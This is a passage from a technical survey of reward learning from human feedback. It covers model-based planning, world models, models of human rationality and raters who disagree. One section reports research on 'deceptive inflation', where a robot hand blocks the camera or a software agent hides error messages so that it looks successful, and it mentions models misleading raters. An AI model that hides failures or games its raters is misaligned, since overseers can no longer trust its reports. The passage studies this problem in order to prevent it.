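Defenders of DPO can also point out that several objections to it apply to the two-stage method too. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent cyclic preferences either, and a strong KL penalty keeps both methods close to the reference policy even when that policy is bad. Over-optimisation follows similar curves in both.

Liu and colleagues consider DPO most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well, and a separate reward model better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about people may be wrong. According to the results on coverage, DPO's comparisons should also include answers like those the trained model will give. DPO therefore suits a last round of training on style or helpfulness, with recent comparisons of the same model's answers. If the model must discover answers that nobody has compared, such as a new way to solve a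 programming problem, it needs a reward that can score them as it writes them.

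## Model-based methods: learning the environment as well as the goal

When a language model generates text, the next state is simply the current text plus the chosen token, but a robot has to find out what its actions do. A dynamics model predicts those effects, which is different from a reward model's job of predicting what people will judge to be good. An agent such as PEBBLE is therefore still model-free, because it learns a reward model but no dynamics model.

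### What a dynamics model adds

If the corridor agent has a model of where each action leads from each cell, it can calculate a new policy when a new answer from the person changes its reward estimate, without walking the corridor again. It can train in the model while the person is away. It can also show the person a simulated run and ask for a judgement before acting that way in the corridor.

Many such agents use model predictive control. The agent simulates many action sequences from its current state and picks the one with the highest predicted return. It carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

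The model can be given, as it was for VI-TAMER, or learned. Learning the dynamics requires data but no labels, since bad driving shows how a car responds just as well as good driving does. A learned model therefore reduces the number of human judgements needed but requires more experience.

Even with a model, the agent has to search in the right places. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) had a TAMER agent plan by tree search, which has the same local bias that limited one version of VI-TAMER. To draw the agent towards the goal, they used Abbeel and Ng's projection method to form an initial reward estimate from one demonstration, then refined it with live feedback. In a 30-state grid, with one of the researchers doing all the training, this greatly reduced the feedback needed to reach the best policy. At γ = 0.9,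 the share of negative feedback fell from 76% to 61%.

### Helicopter aerobatics

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, taught radio-controlled helicopters to perform flips, loops and complete airshows. No textbook formula predicts how a particular helicopter will respond, and it is hard to write down a path that a helicopter can actually fly. The researchers learned both from an expert pilot:

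1. The pilot flew for 20 minutes while varying each control, and the researchers fitted a crude model that predicts the helicopter's accelerations.
2. The pilot demonstrated the manoeuvre about ten times. From the best five or so, an algorithm inferred the path the pilot had intended.
3. The same flights supplied corrections to the crude model along that path.
4. A controller followed the path, using a reward that penalised deviations from it. If the flight wasn't accurate enough, the researchers added its data to the dynamics model and planned again.

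The algorithm treats every demonstration as a noisy recording of one hidden path. Averaging the demonstrations wouldn't have worked, because the pilot flew each at a different speed and the average might be impossible to fly. The algorithm alternates between aligning the recordings in time and estimating the path, which must also fit the dynamics model. Mistakes that differ from flight to flight largely cancel out, and although a mistake the pilot makes every time would remain, the researchers could add advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

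In some manoeuvres, the crude model's prediction of vertical acceleration was wrong by up to 3g, mainly because it left out the air moving around the helicopter. These errors recurred at the same points of a manoeuvre. The researchers therefore fitted a separate model for each moment t, giving data from moment t′ the weight

exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

When σ is 1 second, data from half a second away has a weight of 0.78, and data from two seconds away has a weight of 0.02. The result is accurate only near the intended path, which is enough to fly it.

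The controller replanned 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead and using a precomputed estimate of the penalties after that. Adding data from the helicopter's own flights cut the average position error in one airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. One manoeuvre, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, had failed repeatedly in an earlier system that used target paths the researchers wrote by hand. It worked on the first attempt with a learned path. The helicopter also landed 25 times with its engine disabled, each time without damage.

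### ReQueST: judging behaviour before it happens

The helicopter's pilot could demonstrate the goal safely. If an agent has to learn what to avoid from feedback on its own behaviour, it may have to drive off the road before anyone can label that as bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which asks about imagined behaviour instead. After learning a dynamics model from recorded behaviour, it repeats three steps:

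1. It creates four kinds of imagined run: one with the highest predicted reward, one with the lowest, one on which several reward models disagree, and one unlike anything the person has judged.
2. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The reward models train on all the labels so far.

The agent starts acting, by model predictive control, once the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. Each imagined run τ maximises

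J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J measures the quality sought, such as disagreement, and p(τ) is the run's probability under the learned model of the environment. A small λ allows informative but unrealistic runs, and a large one keeps them plausible.

Runs with the highest predicted reward can expose reward hacking early. In a navigation task, the first demonstrations ended in a goal region above and to the right of the start, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction was good. The runs it rated highest were in the far corner, and "neutral" labels there corrected the model.

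In the final test of this task, the agent started beside a trap that it was unlikely to have encountered in training. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour failed 75% of the time and never reached the goal. However, the test favoured ReQueST, which had no advantage when the agent started from its usual position. The researchers had also programmed the dynamics by hand and used a program to supply the labels. A car-racing game with dynamics learned from images gave better evidence, because ReQueST outperformed the alternatives without a change in starting position.

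### A test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people supplying all the data. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model, while judging imagined runs took only 10 hours. The contractors drew a curve over each clip to show how good every moment was, based mainly on the distance to the nearest apple. An agent that maximised this reward would stand next to an apple instead of eating it, so the researchers programmed a bonus for eating one.

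| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | Not applicable |
| Model-free, with the true reward | 3 | Over 900 at best |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer, all by contractors |

ReQueST's agent was much safer to train but worse at the task. In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the model-free agent's reward, and that agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of eating apples. ReQueST's reward model didn't depend on the blocks, and ReQueST was the only method that could do the task.

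The dynamics model took 16 times as much human time as the reward model. Learning a dynamics model is therefore a poor way to save labour on a single task, though it may be a good way to avoid accidents. The extra time is easier to justify if the same model can be used for many tasks. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some accidents happen with little warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so safe recordings may contain nothing close to the accident.

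Generating ReQueST's imagined runs takes a lot of computing, and the person has to stay available between rounds. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) instead has the person drive inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, where they are free to crash. The person then compares segments of these drives and can mark one as unsafe. With the paper's example weights, an ordinary preference has a target probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1 under the Bradley–Terry model. A preference based on safety has a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. In tests with real users, this approach needed much less computing than other ways of generating segments. The safety reasons could make the deployed agent safer, though this sometimes reduced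 its performance.

### Comparisons from inside the planner

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, get their comparisons almost for free. Their method, MoP-RL, first explores to learn the dynamics, then plans with the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample a set of action sequences and simulate each in the learned model.
2. Keep the sequences with the highest predicted reward.
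3. Sample new sequences similar to those, and repeat.
4. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, then start again from the new state.

The early rounds contain poor plans and the later ones good plans, so the clips available for comparison vary in quality. MoP-RL picks the pairs whose comparison should give the most information about the reward. It can also start from a few demonstrations, in which case it trains a policy to imitate them, runs that policy inside the model with different amounts of random noise, and assumes that less noise means better behaviour. This gives the reward model thousands of rankings without asking a person to compare clips or running the policy in the real environment.

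The researchers compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE in a simple maze, with 60 comparisons for each.

| Method | Runs before comparisons began | Runs while learning from comparisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% |
| PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| MoP-RL with two demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |

MoP-RL learned the person's goal in far fewer runs than PEBBLE, but it needed about three times as many in total. If several people each have a different goal and both methods can reuse their early exploration, the totals are equal at five people, assuming 30 runs per person for MoP-RL and 200 for PEBBLE. With more people, MoP-RL needs fewer runs. In a version of the maze where the agent received only images, MoP-RL was better even for one goal. It succeeded 69% of the time after 2,800 runs and ten demonstrations,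 while PEBBLE never succeeded after 8,300 runs. A program answered all the comparisons without mistakes, so the experiments don't show how MoP-RL performs when people make mistakes.

### Dueling posterior sampling

The methods so far treat learning the dynamics and learning the goal as mostly separate jobs. Dueling posterior sampling, from Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a probability distribution over each and updates both after every pair of runs:

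1. Draw one possible dynamics model and one possible reward function at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. Calculate the best policy for that combination.
3. Repeat both steps to get a second policy.
4. Carry out both policies and ask the person which run was better.
5. Update the dynamics from the observed steps, and the reward from the answer.

While the agent is uncertain, the draws differ widely and so do the two policies, which makes it explore. As evidence accumulates, the policies become more alike.

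To update the reward, the algorithm counts how often each run took each action in each state. If one corridor run goes straight to the goal and the other first steps back in cell 1, their counts differ only in that step back. A preference for the first run is therefore direct evidence only against stepping back in cell 1.

Novoseller and colleagues measure performance by regret over the whole of training, meaning the reward lost by not following the best policy from the beginning. (In the regret model of preferences, the word refers to a single segment.) With S states, A actions and T steps, they prove that regret eventually grows at a rate of

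S · √(2AT · log A)

When the number of steps grows a hundredfold, total regret grows only tenfold, so the average regret per step falls to a tenth. This was the first such guarantee for learning from preferences between trajectories. It holds with high probability, but only in the long run and for a finite set of states. It also assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its advantage in reward, instead of following the Bradley–Terry curve.

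In three small simulated tasks, the algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to one that received the true rewards. But the agent has to carry out every run it asks about, so the method lacks ReQueST's safety advantage. It suits settings where trying a behaviour takes about as much effort as asking about it.

### How errors add up, and how planners find them

A small error rate matters more in a long plan. If each predicted step is right with a fixed probability and errors are independent, the chance that a whole plan contains no errors is:

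| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Many model errors are harmless, and replanning corrects some of the others. But planning also makes some errors worse, because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, and that prediction may be mistaken. Suppose the corridor model is right about five of the six possible moves but predicts that stepping back in cell 1 leads to the goal. With a reward of −1 per step, this shortcut has a predicted return of −1, compared with −3 for the real route. The agent steps back, stays in cell 1, and makes the same plan again. Replanning helps here only if the agent also learns from the failed step.

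*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem formally. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, and derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of safety is possible.

When the reward is also learned, the planner can exploit errors in both the dynamics model and the reward model. The reward model was probably never trained on imagined states that could never occur, so the reward it predicts for them may be far too high. With reward errors alone, the best-looking of 100 equally good answers was overrated by about 2.5. If the dynamics model adds independent errors of the same size, the best-looking of 100 equally good plans is overrated by about 3.5.

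Human feedback can even reinforce the problem. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an imagined run that reaches the goal of a maze faster by passing through a wall. Someone asked which run does the task better may choose that one.

### Remedies

The usual protection is pessimism, where the agent trains several dynamics models and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever they disagree. If only one of three corridor models predicts the shortcut, the penalty can make the real route score higher than the shortcut. But the agent also avoids unfamiliar behaviour that would have worked. Collecting real data where the plans lead, as the helicopter researchers did, fixes the model itself but may be expensive or dangerous.

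Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people a different question: which of two imagined runs is more realistic? They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace a run's total reward with its log-probability under the dynamics model, ℓ:

P = σ(ℓ(first run) − ℓ(second run))

Training the model on the answers makes it assign higher probability to realistic transitions. But each comparison provides little information about a complicated model. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, training on a million comparisons produced about the same error as training on 1,000 real transitions. The RENEW algorithm therefore starts with an existing model and mostly collects comparisons of runs from states where the predictions of several versions of that model differ.

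In 20-by-20 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of transitions the model predicted correctly from 87.9% to 94.9%. When the runs started from random states, the share reached 93.2%. If the transitions in a plan were typical, the increase to 94.9% would raise the chance of an error-free 10-step plan from 28% to 59%. In Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons from random starting states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. A program that knew the true dynamics judged every comparison. People are good at spotting an object that passes through a wall, but they may not notice smaller errors that a planner could also exploit.

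### Large world models

Researchers often call a learned simulator a world model, especially if it works from images. ReQueST needed 160 hours of exploration for one kind of arena, whereas newer world models first learn from video that wasn't recorded for the task. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, which trained on over a million hours of video before its developers refined it on robot data. Many robots and tasks could then share what a model has learned about dynamics, and human feedback would be needed only to specify what each user wants.

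Researchers now also use comparisons to train the world model itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback*, have a robot world model generate several possible futures and train it on comparisons between them. Visual feedback is about whether the predicted images look right, and semantic feedback is about whether the predicted events make sense for the task. Using both gave better scores from an outside AI judge than visual feedback alone, with similar image quality. The method resembles AI feedback for language models. It improves predictions, but a planner that relies on a more convincing video may still get details such as contact force wrong. The idea is attracting a good deal of work; the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites several other papers from the same year on rewards for robot world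 models.

For driving, a world model is attractive mainly because a policy can practise rare and dangerous situations without causing them. These situations also have the least data, so a learned model is most likely to be wrong about them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on. They also note that large video models still produce objects that vanish or pass through solid surfaces. A world model may therefore be more useful for finding situations that a driving policy handles badly than for proving that the policy is safe.

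### Where model-free methods remain the default

If an accurate, fast simulator already exists, there is little reason to learn a model of the environment. Game-playing agents and simulated walkers can practise in the simulator for millions of steps, and a model-free policy then acts without searching through plans at every step. With no learned dynamics model, the policy also can't exploit that model's errors. Robots that learn by imitating large sets of demonstrations can also choose actions without predicting their consequences.

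An agent can get some of the benefit of learned dynamics without planning. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first train part of the reward model to capture how actions change the state, which requires no human labels. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method worked as well with 50 comparisons as existing methods did with 500.

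Learned dynamics are even less necessary when a language model writes a single answer, because it can generate several answers and have them scored. But planning a longer conversation would require a model of the user.

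## What the algorithms assume about the person

To learn a goal from feedback, an algorithm needs a rule that connects what people want to the signals they give. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a single formula covers most of these rules, even though the ones for taxi routes, video clips and button presses look quite different.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

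In this formula, the person picks one option, c, from a set C. A reward function can score a robot's behaviour, but it can't score a push on the arm or a press of a switch. Each option therefore stands for some behaviour, ψ(c). The probability of picking c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ over c′ in C of exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks better options. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With every possible path as an option, it is the maximum-entropy formula for taxi routes. For other kinds of feedback, only the options and their meanings change:

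| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Staying still from now on, or finishing the planned path |
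| Reward button | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Suppose stopping is worth 0, β is 1, and a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2. A person would press the off switch with probability 0.12 if the plan is good and 0.88 if it is bad. A press therefore raises the probability that the plan is bad from 50% to 88%, and the robot can use this information in its later plans. People can also reveal preferences without meaning to. If the shortest way across a room leads over a carpet with no footprints on it, people have probably been avoiding the carpet.

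The last row of the table fits the evidence that people's feedback depends on how the agent usually behaves. The formula is still in use. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

A comparison includes the options the person chose between, but a demonstration doesn't, so the designer has to guess them. Suppose a robot sees someone take a long detour around a door. If the robot assumes the door was open, it will infer that the person dislikes going through it. But if the door was locked, the detour isn't evidence of that. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors, which can be catastrophic.

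### The rationality parameter

In the corridor, with a reward of −1 per step, a direct run is worth 1 more than a run that wastes a step. At β = 0, people choose between the two at random. They pick the direct run 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a strict constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the assumption that people settle for something good enough. Of all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best average reward by a given amount, the formula describes the most random. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

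An algorithm can't learn both β and the scale of the rewards from the same choices, because only their product appears in the formula for the choice probabilities. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Designers often set β to 1, which rescales the learned rewards but doesn't change which behaviour is best.

This becomes a problem when the algorithm pools feedback from several people. If it assumes β = 1 for everyone, its estimates will show a careful rater with a β of 3 minding a wasted step three times as much as a careless rater with a β of 1, even if both mind it equally. The inconsistent ratings that Ji and Chen analysed suggest that a single β may not describe even one person for a whole session.

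The formula also gives the same probabilities if both β and the rewards change sign. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish someone who wants to reach the goal from someone who wants to avoid it but reliably picks the option they like less. Algorithms rule out the second person by assuming that β isn't negative.

### Separating goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem goes well beyond one formula. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. Many combinations can explain the same behaviour, such as always going forward in the corridor:

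| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal | Well |
| To stay away from the goal | By choosing the worst plan |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the reward |
| To step forward for its own sake | By looking only at the next step |

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, observing the person in new environments can reduce the ambiguity about their reward function. If the observer makes no assumptions about the planner, which maps rewards to behaviour, the ambiguity may remain, because a planner can account for whatever the person does in any environment. An agent in this position can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously, because for any policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

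When several explanations fit a person's behavior, researchers usually prefer the simplest, but this doesn't settle what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra lines can turn the program for any explanation into one that works out what the person does and adds a planner that always does it, whatever the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than one in which the person acts purely from habit. Reversing the signs in both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity can't rule out that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want.

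A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their results about the habit and reversed explanations depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

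People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation. The rule that β isn't negative is a simple example. Their result is therefore a good reason to state such assumptions, but it doesn't show that learning from behaviour is hopeless.

One response is to learn the planner from extra data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn a person's biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks. This is easier if the person is nearly rational or if the observer already knows the goal in some of the tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the 2019 paper concluded that learning biases was difficult without prior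 knowledge.

An algorithm can also assume that the person has a particular kind of bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and infer how strong it is along with the person's goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that when the algorithm knows which bias a person has, the bias sometimes makes the reward easier to infer.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*Human irrationality* also tested what happens when the algorithm ignores the bias and assumes noisy rationality, using random MDPs and a simulated car. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves. Suppose someone who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes they considered both will infer that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

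In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors an algorithm can tolerate in its model of the person. They assume the algorithm has unlimited demonstrations and finds a reward that explains them under that model. They then ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

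| Assumption about the person | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β · Q\*) | Any, as long as the person can take every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | Hard to state simply | A wrong weight on the bonus |

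The formula in the second row predicts that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes do more harm. Someone who goes forward 60% of the time in every cell doesn't fit this formula, but an algorithm that uses it will still learn that going forward is best. If the person steps back from cell 1 more often than they step forward, the algorithm will learn the wrong thing.

None of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. The discount factor γ matters because potential-based shaping cancels out at only one value of γ. If an algorithm assumes the wrong value, the reward it infers may include shaping that changes the best policy under the true one. This is worrying because designers often choose γ fairly arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this lack of robustness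 should extend to most other models of behaviour.

These results concern exact agreement. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two functions rank all policies the same way. They concluded that a very mild error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

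Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also begin with a negative result. In any task with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the algorithm expects and still cause an error in the reward more than half as large as the largest possible error. But the person would have to behave very strangely, differing from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset.

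They then prove that such failures can't happen if people's choices respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise must not make it more attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most

(2/c) · D

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people should lead to better rewards.

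To test this, Hong and colleagues used grid worlds and a lunar-landing game with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, underestimated chance, misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning the game. The error in the reward grew no faster than the error in the model. The researchers also cloned the behaviour of ten people playing the landing game. These players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The algorithm's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the assumed policy got closer to their own.

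In each of these tests, the algorithm had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, which leaves far more room for error. They note that their negative results may not hold if the designer can narrow down the possible rewards. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm.

Skalse and Abate also object that the optimistic bound assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures the distance between parameters, which can be misleading. In the corridor, rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 per step are very close, but an agent maximizing the first would stay and an agent maximizing the second would leave. Hong and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to learning one or two unknown preferences in a well-understood task, while Skalse and Abate's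 warning is more relevant to inferring a person's goals in general.

### Raters who disagree

When raters disagree, a Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as noise around one shared score, but some of it reflects different values.

Suppose 55% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 45% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 55% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But A's average value is 0.55, and B's is 4.5.

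Now suppose that the second group values B at only 1.1. The average value of B falls to about 0.5, so A is better on average, but everyone still gives the same answers. No algorithm can tell from these comparisons which option is better on average, however many comparisons it has.

Noisy answers would carry a little information about how much people care. At β = 1, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time, and the second would almost always pick B, so A would win just 40% of comparisons. Above a β of about 2.3, A would win most comparisons again. The comparisons would also look almost the same whether the second group valued B at 10 or at 1,000.

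*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects which answer a rater chooses but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can represent any scores.

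Under this rule, the winner can depend on which other answers are in the data. For example, the data might also include an answer C that both groups like less than B. The first group ranks the answers A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
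| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

B now ranks first, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The first group could return A to first place by falsely ranking C above B, which would cut B's average to 45%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The ranking by Borda count matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The two rankings may differ when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. But maximising the average can favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

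Asking for numerical ratings is one remedy, because an ordinary least-squares fit does converge to the average. This works only if people use the scale in comparable ways. Nash learning instead mixes answers in proportions that reflect a divided population. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that first detects the disagreement. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, for example a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that A beats B is

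Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an answer that people judge by different standards. A designer can examine such answers, or rank all answers by a low percentile of their predicted scores.

They tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which standard applied to which comparison. They then gave the model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

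| Reward model | Comparisons used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, without caution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, because without it the distributional model did worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only how reward models score existing answers and did not train a chatbot on those scores. Caution also has a drawback when the disagreement is between people. It penalises any answer that divides them, so it could again rank the information about student grants below other answers.

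### Raters who see only part of what happened

In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged it from video. The hand sometimes earned positive feedback by stopping between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had succeeded. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this kind of error in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that raters see only some observations, form a belief about what happened, and prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. An algorithm that assumes raters saw everything then learns how good each run looks to them.

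In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads its log. The agent can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try, so the rater values an empty log at −1.2.

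| What the agent does | True average value | How good it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on the rater's comparisons therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Showing errors would look better to the rater only if they believed that more than 83% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

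Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater suspects that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that the learned policy must show at least one of these problems if it looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. These problems also affect DPO, because it learns from the same judgements.

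Similar failures occur in language models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

One remedy is to model what the rater believes. If the algorithm accounts for a rater's mistaken belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can reward grasping the ball instead of placing the hand in front of it. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed. It led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

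Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to identify the right reward function. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The feedback can't determine a separate value for each outcome, so a reward function that favours suppressing errors may still fit all the data.

Writing down a rater's belief about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by features, such as whether a ball is in a hand or whether a program works. They prove that feedback determines the value of every run if the rater's beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate the features. The designer doesn't need to know the rater's exact features, as long as the model's own features can express them. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might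 supply suitable features, but they haven't tested this.

Designers can also give raters more information. They could combine many quick judgements based on partial evidence with a few slower ones based on a full record. Raters could question the agent about what it did, but that requires a way to get truthful answers, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

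## Systems that combine demonstrations, corrections and ratings

Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections have different weaknesses, so many systems use more than one. A demonstration shows a complete way to do a task, including situations that an untrained agent would rarely reach, but it also contains the demonstrator's mistakes. A comparison can resolve a detail that a demonstration leaves open, but it gives at most one bit of information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of human work. A correction supplies data exactly where the agent fails, as in DAgger, but gives little information about the rest of the task. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that corrections generally accompany other types of feedback.

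### In sequence or in one likelihood

Some systems use the signals in sequence, as the language-model pipeline does with example responses and then comparisons. Other systems treat every signal as evidence about a single reward. For each candidate reward, they use the noisy-choice formula to calculate the probability of each demonstration and each answer, then multiply these probabilities.

Suppose an algorithm starts with two equally likely rewards for the corridor, −1 for every step or −1 only for steps taken in cell 1. The person can take three routes:

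| Route | Total if every step costs 1 | Total if only cell 1 costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −3 | −1 |
| One wasted step in cell 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Detour from cell 3 back to cell 2 | −5 | −1 |

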